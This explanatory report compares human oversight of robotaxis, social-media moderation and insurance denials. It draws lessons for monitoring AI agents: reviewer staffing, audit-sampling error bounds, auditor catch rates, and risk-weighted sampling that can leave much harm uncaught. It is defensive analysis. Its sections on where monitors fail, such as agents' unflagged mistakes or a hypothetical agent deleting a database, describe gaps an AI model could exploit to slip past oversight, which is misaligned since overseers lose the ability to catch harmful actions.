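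A remote assistant helps a car only when it sends a request, so the labour cost per car depends on how many requests it sends per mile. Suppose a robotaxi covers 12 miles in an hour, sends a request every four miles and needs 40 seconds of attention each time. Its three requests take two minutes, which costs 67 cents at $20 an hour, whereas a driver would cost $20. If the car sends a request only every eight miles, this cost halves. The firm also pays assistants for the time they spend waiting for requests.

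### Cruise in 2023

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that it had about 1.5 workers for every vehicle, and that these workers stepped in to help every few miles. Some readers concluded that the cars weren't really driving themselves.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the forum Hacker News, according to Gizmodo, that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas, which was low enough that reducing it further would not save much money. The company later added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that cars often started one before it was certain that they needed it. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

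The two staffing figures are compatible because they count different people. Staffing one position around the clock takes just over four employees, so one assistant on duty per 15 to 20 cars means 0.21 to 0.28 employees per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5 workers per car. The other workers presumably did the kind of work that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lists for its own operations, such as repairing, charging and cleaning the cars, guarding depots and testing.

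Vogt's remark about cost therefore seems right. At $20 an hour, 1.5 full-time workers per car cost about $62,000 a year, and remote assistants would account for $9,000 to $12,000 of that. Cruise had more to gain from cheaper maintenance than from fewer requests for assistance.

### Waymo in 2026

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Waymo replied on 17 February that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that each week the fleet drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) still gave these staffing figures at the end of March.

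About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. They train by shadowing colleagues and replaying real events in a simulator, and must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. A senior team, all in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. On average an assistant's advice reaches the car within "a matter of seconds", though Waymo doesn't give an exact figure.

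Waymo has about 43 cars per remote assistant on duty. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 employees and would cost about $12 million a year at $20 an hour, or 59 cents a ride.

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per assistant | 15–20 | About 43 |
| Assistants counted | Probably those on duty | Those on duty, including the senior team |
| Cars counted | Driverless vehicles | Whole fleet |
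| Miles between assistance sessions | 4–5 | Not disclosed |
| Share of time assisted | 2–4% | Not disclosed |

The comparison probably makes Waymo look better than it should. Waymo's fleet includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair, which need little help, while Cruise may have counted only cars on the road. However, Waymo's count of 70 includes people who spend their time on collisions and towing. Cruise did not make clear whether it counted assistants on duty or all those on the payroll, but the second reading is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Each assistant on duty would then have had 60 or more cars, and if those cars ran all day, helping each one even 2% of the time would take more time than one person has.

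The higher ratio also doesn't prove that Waymo's cars need help less often. They drive about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If they needed help every four to five miles, as Cruise's did, each assistant would handle 68 to 85 sessions an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds. That pace would be exhausting, but it is possible if most answers take a few seconds.

### Fewer requests and larger teams

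Waymo says that better software has materially reduced its requests per mile, and that it expects to adjust staffing as the rate keeps falling. It publishes no figures for this. At Motional, another robotaxi company, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Motional also trains its software on plans that assistants have reviewed, so some of its spending on assistance reduces the need for it later.

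Another way to raise the ratio is *pooling*, in which one large team handles requests from every car. If cars need help at random times, a small team needs a lot of spare capacity, because two or three of its cars will sometimes need help at once. In a large fleet, the peaks and lulls mostly cancel out. If an average of R cars need help at once, and each needs it independently of the others, the number typically varies by about √R, which is 100% of the average when R is 1 but only 14% when R is 50.

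Suppose each car needs help 2.5% of the time and the firm wants less than a 2% chance of having more open requests than assistants.

| Cars served | Average number needing help | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 65 | 31 |

Fifty separate teams would need 150 assistants in total to serve 2,000 cars, while one shared team would need 65. Pooling therefore more than doubles the number of cars per assistant without any improvement in the cars. Some of Waymo's advantage over Cruise, which had a much smaller fleet, could come from pooling alone. However, if each car needs help 2.5% of the time, an assistant can serve at most 40 cars, even with no idle time. Exceeding that limit requires cars that need help less often or answers that take less time.

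Waymo's system is close to this model. An assistant who finishes a request returns to a general pool and may next answer a request from a car in another city. If one centre has an outage, the software moves its work to the others. Assistants take a separate test for each type of request, which limits pooling because a request can go only to someone qualified to answer it. The tests also keep inexperienced staff away from difficult cases.

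### The San Francisco power cut

Pooling remote assistants across cars works only while the cars ask for help independently. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer.

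Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside assistance, an average of almost two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

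Waymo has not published how many requests were waiting or for how long. It reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which allows a rough estimate. If every crossing had led to a request and each request had taken 30 seconds to answer, the requests would have taken about 58 hours of work. Spread over 11 hours, that would have occupied five or six assistants. If most of the requests had come within one hour, they would have occupied nearly the whole worldwide team of 70, who also had other cities to serve.

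Delays can also generate more requests. A car waiting at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, creating a confusing scene that can lead other driverless cars to request help. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Assistants who treat each car separately may spend time on one that cannot move until another does.

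The best-documented delay was on a separate hotline that Waymo provides for emergency services. The director of the city's emergency department told a hearing that the department had called it 31 times and that one employee had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's (SFCTA) account of the same hearing, reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in assistance requests for slow answers on the hotline. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person.

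Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In a statement quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, Waymo attributed some of the delays to the power cut's effect on local connectivity. More assistants might not have prevented those delays, because they can't answer requests that don't reach them.

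### More staff or fewer questions

At the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said that Waymo needed more staff and a much larger workforce to call on in emergencies. Doubling the number of assistants on duty would cost another $12 million a year at $20 an hour, and the extra 70 would have little to do on most days, so keeping people on call would be cheaper. Participants also discussed paying workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help with stalled cars.

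Waymo's main change was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from staff. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark traffic signals. An alert also warns the company when requests suddenly increase. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in the early days of its service and was now adapting them to its current scale.

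This change reduces the review rate. Whether it is safe depends on how often assistants had told a car not to go, which Waymo doesn't publish. If they almost always agreed with the car, the confirmations mostly added delay. But if they stopped even one car in 200 from entering a junction at a bad moment, they would have prevented about 35 such mistakes over 7,000 signals.

The robotaxi company Zoox describes another option, which is to monitor its assistants' workload and take cars out of service when it gets too high. This matches the number of agents to the number of reviewers, but the company loses rides. Waymo did the same in San Francisco, but only about 55 minutes after the surge began.

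### Disclosure, offshoring and fatigue

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on his investigation. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would mislead, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and that figure would avoid the problem.

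Waymo has sometimes been more secretive than it needed to be. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company refused to give California regulators the number of stopped cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number three weeks later. At the San Francisco hearing in March, it declined to state the ratio of assistants to cars, although anyone could already calculate it from the letter to Markey.

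Waymo is the only one of the seven that uses assistants abroad. Markey and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, have raised concerns about this, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. A message between them and a car takes about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 from the American centres. Waymo replies that it trains them on American road rules and gives them only simpler tasks.

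The licence seems a more serious concern than the added delay. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters to a car waiting at a junction, and the delays that mattered in the power cut lasted minutes. But knowledge of local rules can matter a great deal. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The report does not establish where that assistant worked or what licence they held.

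The school-bus case also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if it detects an obstacle there, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something its software could not determine.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman questions whether assistants are legally just advisers. He argues that a person who supplies even one input may count as a driver, and that a car could count as under human supervision for the seconds it is requesting help. If regulators agreed, Waymo would probably have trouble keeping half of its assistants overseas.

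Markey also asked the companies about fatigue, though his report makes no finding on it. Their answers differ considerably. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo lets tired assistants log out at any time and passes their requests to others. It also evaluates assistants partly on how long they take to handle requests, which may encourage quick answers, and immediately withdraws their certification if they make a mistake. None of the seven companies gave an error rate in its reply, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement keeps assistants most accurate.

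In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation on where assistants work, network delay, qualifications and reporting. The announcement does not mention a minimum number of assistants or a maximum wait during an emergency. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal after the power cut that there is also a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

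### How far software agents resemble robotaxis

Software agents, like driverless cars, can share a pool of reviewers and can all need help at once. Thousands of agents may run the same model and use the same services, so an expired certificate or a redesigned payment page could send most of them to a reviewer within minutes. A firm that had staffed for an ordinary day would then have a backlog like Waymo's.

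Delays usually do less harm with software agents, though. A stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, but a firm can often leave an agent's request to send an invoice until the next morning. The firm can therefore run its reviewers closer to full capacity than a robotaxi company can.

Requests from AI agents are harder to review than those from driverless cars. A trained assistant can often see within seconds whether a lane is clear, but deciding whether an agent should delete a database table may take several minutes and require someone who knows the system. If each request took ten times as long and agents sent requests as often as Waymo's cars, one reviewer could handle about four agents instead of 43. Even at 43 agents per reviewer, a million agents would need about 23,000 reviewers on duty at all times, or nearly 100,000 employees to cover every shift.

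Remote assistance is also a poor model for catching harmful actions. A robotaxi's software sends a request for help when it registers doubt, and the assistant's main job is to get the car moving again. Waymo's assistants don't watch for mistakes that the software makes without registering doubt. The company relies on the driving software to prevent those, and reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. A firm that staffed its software agents the same way would need another safeguard against such mistakes, because they wouldn't trigger a request for help.

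## Content moderation and audit sampling

Waymo's assistants mostly respond to requests from cars. Social media firms have a harder job, because their software makes most of its mistakes without requesting human help. *Content moderation* means deciding which posts, videos and accounts break a platform's rules, then removing them or limiting who sees them. Facebook began to filter violent extremism automatically in 2017, according to HuffPost Greece's *Meta*. Moderation is probably the longest-running attempt to have people check automated decisions at very large volume.

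### What the platforms report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database for every moderation action that affects a user. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. At 30 seconds each, about 3,600 people on eight-hour shifts could recheck them all, slightly fewer than the number of moderators TikTok alone has for the EU.

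Those are only the cases in which a platform acted. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 35 billion uploads. Spending 30 seconds on each upload would take about 400,000 people on shift every day, so people could recheck the videos that software removes but not all the videos it leaves up.

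In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. This share depends on the kind of violation, as Facebook's figures in the table show. They cover the EU in the first half of 2025 and come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share removed automatically |
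|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the overall share falls from 81% to 66%. In 2025 people still made most of the decisions that depend on context, such as whether a remark is a threat or a joke.

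Facebook also had people review every notice of illegal content that users filed under the DSA, apart from duplicates. Users filed about 654,000 notices in six months, and the median time to a first action was 9.2 hours. If each notice took five minutes, fewer than 60 full-time reviewers could handle them all. Facebook can afford full human review here because the workload depends on how often people complain, not on how much they post.

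Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness of all eight platforms' DSA data. X sent almost no statements for the first 56 days of the period, and TikTok's typically arrived 17.6 days after the decision. Earlier research they cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their database entries described the same kind of action as not fully automated. The automated shares above come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't fully check them.

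### Stated error rates and appeals

Social Media Today reports that, according to TikTok, 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. With about 105 million automated removals, the other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. The true number may be higher. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 4.8% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025 (8.4 million of 175 million), and it can reinstate only videos that someone looks at again.

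Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the *precision* of its content removals, which is the share that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake. For the third quarter of 2025, Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives Meta's count as at least 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta also describes that quarter's errors as less than 0.1% of all content produced, which is accurate but makes them look much rarer. An agent developer can likewise report mistaken blocks as a share of all blocks or of all agent actions.

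Appeals produce a far higher figure. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission data showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the reversal rate can be much higher than the error rate across all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly, and 80 users appeal, including all 24 with a good case. The platform would reverse 30% of appeals even though only 2.4% of its removals were mistaken.

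Precision and reversed removals also don't measure harmful content that stays up. Some of these cases reach Appeals Centre Europe, which its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes as an independent body certified under the DSA to settle disputes between users and platforms. According to Courthouse News, it reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to take down reported hate speech, and overturned 70% of the refusals. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. These cases come only from users who cared enough to go to an outside body, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often platforms wrongly refuse ordinary reports. They do show that platforms leave up content that breaks their own rules even after users report it.

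### How TikTok and Meta replaced moderators

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Two years later it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer, though 64 more than in the previous half-year.

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). In July 2026 it announced about 300 job cuts in Ireland, and *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes others in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. In August it cut 250 jobs in the United States and said it would close its Nashville office (Begeek, *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis*, 2026).

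TikTok described the Irish cuts as a reorganisation to strengthen its global safety operations, partly through new technology. *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) reports that the company also promised hundreds of new specialist posts in Dublin. TikTok gave efficiency as the reason for the American cuts. Removals by people fell sharply worldwide over the same period. People removed about 23 million videos in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% of them automatically, which leaves fewer than 6 million removed by people. Some of the fall could come from a change in how TikTok counts.

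Meta relied more on contractors than on employees for moderation. The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026) puts the number of contractors in the tens of thousands. In 2025 Meta ended a contract in Barcelona, which affected 2,059 workers, according to a Spanish union quoted in Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta gave about half of its human moderation requests to large language models over that year and planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's article adds that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year.

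Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the switch to AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it argues that the new systems are better and says it will switch to them only where they consistently outperform its existing methods. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. In one test, AI caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account.

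Moderation can injure the people who do it, which is a good reason to automate some of it whatever the cost. Former contractors in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.50 an hour, described post-traumatic stress from reviewing graphic material. At that wage, a 30-second decision costs 1.25 cents, before the outsourcing firm's overheads and profit. If Meta can save billions by replacing a workforce that includes people paid so little, a firm that needs skilled reviewers for its agents will face much more pressure to replace them.

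Staff at both companies say the software isn't ready. TikTok moderators quoted in Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare* say it mistakes hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood, and has trouble with users who evade it with emoji combinations. Meta employees describe "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One told The Guardian that they tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and learned that the whole team was gone. Meta employees also say the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English.

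Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, called TikTok's cuts a real risk to the lives of its users, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială va decide ce vezi pe internet*. The European Commission has focused on procedure. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions breach the DSA. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed both systems to comply, The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) reports. A working appeal system matters more when software makes the first decision, but it doesn't address harmful posts that nobody reports.

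### Quality before and after the cuts

The companies have not published a clean comparison of quality before and after they replaced moderators. TikTok claimed 99.1% accuracy for automated moderation in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and 97.6% a year later, so the error rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4%. But Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later figure comes from the first report that counted comments. Total removals rose from 27.8 million in one half-year to 112 million in the next. The software may be worse at judging comments than videos, so the higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that quality declined.

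Meta's figures are weak evidence for the opposite. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Both figures were slightly higher by mid-2026, after Meta had expanded its use of language models, so mistaken removals probably did not become more common on average. But Meta was already replacing moderators when it first published global precision, so there is no equivalent figure from before the change. Meta had also relaxed its rules in January 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) credits efforts to reduce over-enforcement with cutting weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. An effect that large could hide a moderate change caused by replacing moderators.

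The closest measure of harmful content that stays up is *prevalence*, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Prevalence alone can't confirm either explanation. Meta had also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence during this period, so some of the change may come from the new method.

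In its broadest direct comparison of AI with people, Meta claims that its language models make 13% fewer errors on average and catch 10% more violations. The figures come from Meta's own tests, and without the underlying rates it is hard to tell how accurate either the models or the people are. A 13% improvement is also modest, since a 15% rise in the number of decisions would bring the total number of errors back to its earlier level. There is a precedent for letting outsiders check such claims. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that received confidential details of how the company sampled and labelled content.

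The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group can count only the cases it hears about, which are a tiny fraction of Meta's mistakes, and it may have heard about more of them because it became better known. The rise is consistent with the employees' complaints but is weak evidence about the overall error rate.

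### Estimating an error rate from a sample

Meta's precision figure comes from audit sampling. People label a sample of removals as correct or mistaken, and the company reports a range for the share that was correct, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes. The same method works for AI agents, and the arithmetic is simple if the sample is random.

Suppose a fraction p of all actions is bad. Each randomly chosen action is good with probability 1 − p, so n checks are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

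chance that n checks include at least one bad action = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one action in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of including a bad one, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes a sample of about 30,000.

The same formula gives a limit on the error rate when an audit finds nothing. The limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

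95% upper bound on the error rate after n clean checks ≈ 3/n

The table shows what it costs to rule out various rates at 30 seconds per check and $20 an hour.

| Rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 25,000 | $500,000 |

Human review behaves like a fixed cost when it is used for measurement, because the formula doesn't include the total number of actions. A firm can rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for $5,000 whether its agents take a million actions a month or a billion.

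Most audits of a platform will find errors, so the aim is to estimate the error rate within some margin. For a rate near p, the 95% margin is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of checks. Measuring an error rate of about 10%, like Meta's, to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 checks. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within the same fifth of its value takes about 960,000. Serious mistakes by agents should be much rarer than moderation errors, so measuring their rate will take many more checks and cost much more.

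An average can also hide a bad result for a small group. If a language accounts for 1% of Meta's removals and precision in that language falls from 91% to 50%, global precision drops by only 0.4 points. A separate sample for each language would reveal the problem. At about 800 checks each, 80 languages would take 64,000 checks, or 533 hours at 30 seconds per check. Meta could easily afford this, and the results would help show whether the employees' complaint about languages other than English is right. A firm with agents in many jobs would likewise need a separate sample for each kind of job.

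### Measuring errors and catching them

Catching individual errors is a different matter. The share that an audit catches is:

share of errors caught = review rate × catch rate

With a 1% random sample and a 90% catch rate, reviewers find 0.9% of the errors. To find half of them, they would have to check 56% of all actions. If agents take a million actions, that is 560,000 checks, which cost about $93,000 at 30 seconds each and $20 an hour. This cost grows in proportion to the number of actions, reaching about $93 million for a billion. Measuring the error rate costs the same for a billion actions as for a million.

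The cost of measurement stays constant as volume grows only if the firm cares about the error rate rather than the number of bad actions. At a billion decisions a month, the number Anthropic's internal monitor checked in August, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 bad actions. A firm that wants to be confident of fewer than 100 bad actions a month must rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million, which takes 30 million checks that find no bad actions and costs $5 million at the same cost per check. If volume doubles and the firm still tolerates only 100 bad actions, the sample has to double too. Someone whose database an agent might delete has good reason to care about the number of deletions as well as the rate.

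Sampling can still prevent harm indirectly. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so one error in a sample may reveal a fault that causes thousands more. A fault that affects one action in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 30,000, and fixing it prevents every later occurrence. Sampling works well for frequent, moderate harm, but not for a single catastrophic action.

Auditors can also miss a brief rise in errors if they look only at quarterly results. In the last quarter of 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Suppose such a bug lasts one day and auditors check 100 removals a day, or 9,000 over a 90-day quarter. They would find about 20 errors that day instead of the usual 10. Auditors who look at each day's results would have a fair chance of noticing, but the quarterly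 error rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Mistakes by the auditors

These formulas assume that an auditor recognises every bad action. If auditors have a catch rate c and wrongly label a fraction f of good actions as bad, the rate they measure is:

measured rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

When auditors miss dangerous actions, the agent looks safer than it is. If they catch 80% of them and raise no false alarms, the measured rate is a fifth below the true rate. Misses also raise the upper limit on the rate after a clean audit of n checks from 3/n to 3/(c × n), where c is the catch rate. If auditors caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, like the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, 30,000 clean checks would put the limit at about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 10,000. The firm would need about 220,000 clean checks to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

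False alarms distort the estimate even more when real errors are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and auditors catch 80% of the bad actions but also mark one good action in 1,000 as bad. They will report an error rate of about 11 in 10,000, roughly 11 times the true rate, and most of the actions they flag will be harmless.

The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta says the increase came from improved reviewer training and procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. If the new labels are right and the content hadn't changed, the earlier reviewers had missed about a third of the violations, so Meta's published figures had been too low, and a larger sample would not have corrected them.

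A firm that knows c and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

Canaries, the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, provide an estimate of c. Planted actions known to be harmless can provide an estimate of f. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the canaries resemble real errors, because auditors may catch a crude planted error and miss a subtle real one.

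Meta sometimes has two people label an item, with a third to break ties. If each person independently catches 80% of bad items, this raises the catch rate to about 90%. A false-alarm rate of 1% per person would fall even more sharply, to about 0.03%, because two people would have to make the same mistake. This method at least doubles the labour, and it helps less if the reviewers share a blind spot or are all tired from the same kind of work.

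### Sampling the riskiest actions

Auditors who review a random sample spend most of their time on harmless actions. Facebook instead uses software to select much of what its moderators see, based on how severe a violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This finds far more violations per hour, but the firm needs to correct for this selection if it also uses the results to measure the error rate.

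Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A guard program marks 10,000 actions as risky, including 80 of the harmful ones. The firm can afford 10,000 reviews a day. For simplicity, assume its reviewers catch every harmful action they see.

| | Random sample | Half the reviews on risky actions, half on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions reviewed | 100 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
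| Other actions reviewed | 9,900 of 990,000 | 5,000 of 990,000 |
| Harmful actions found per day, on average | 1 | 40.1 |

Weighting the sample finds 40 times as much harm for the same money. But a manager who divides the 40 harmful actions found by the 10,000 reviews will get an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 0.01%. The trend can also be misleading, because if a better guard program puts 95 of the 100 harmful actions into the risky group, reviewers will find about 48 a day instead of 40, and the agents will seem to have become worse.

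To correct for this, the firm weights each harmful action it finds by the number of actions it represents. It reviewed one in two of the risky actions, so each harmful action found there counts as two. It reviewed one in 198 of the others, so each harmful action found there counts as 198. The estimates average 100, which is the true number, but they vary widely from day to day. Reviewers find nothing harmful in the low-risk group about nine days out of ten, and on those days the estimate is around 80. When they find one harmful action, it rises to about 280. The firm has to combine several months of reviews to get a stable figure.

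If those 5,000 low-risk checks find no harm on a given day, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the harmful rate in that group, or about 590 actions. The auditors therefore can't rule out that the guard program is missing several times as much harm as it finds. If the firm had put all 10,000 reviews into the risky group, its reviewers would have found 80 harmful actions a day instead of 40, but the firm would have had no upper limit on the harm the program missed. New kinds of harm would be the most likely to go unchecked, because a program built from past cases has no basis for ranking them as risky.

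## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

A firm can review every case and still cut the cost of review by spending less time on each one. American health insurers did this years before AI agents existed. In many states, a doctor who works for the insurer, known as a *medical director*, must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

Cigna's software compares billing codes with a list, and UnitedHealth's predicts how many days of care a patient will need. Neither is an AI agent. Both companies say a doctor makes the final decision to deny coverage.

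### How PxDx works

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a clinic sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the software finds the diagnosis on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs refusals electronically in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that signing 50 refusals took 10 seconds.

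Before PxDx, refusing a claim cost Cigna much more. Staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it, a process that former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. The cost of review therefore kept Cigna from refusing small claims, even when the patient did not need the treatment.

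In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying for the test without any review. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it added the test. If a conventional refusal cost $200, refusing the same claims without PxDx would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings.

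### Seconds per decision

In 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months.

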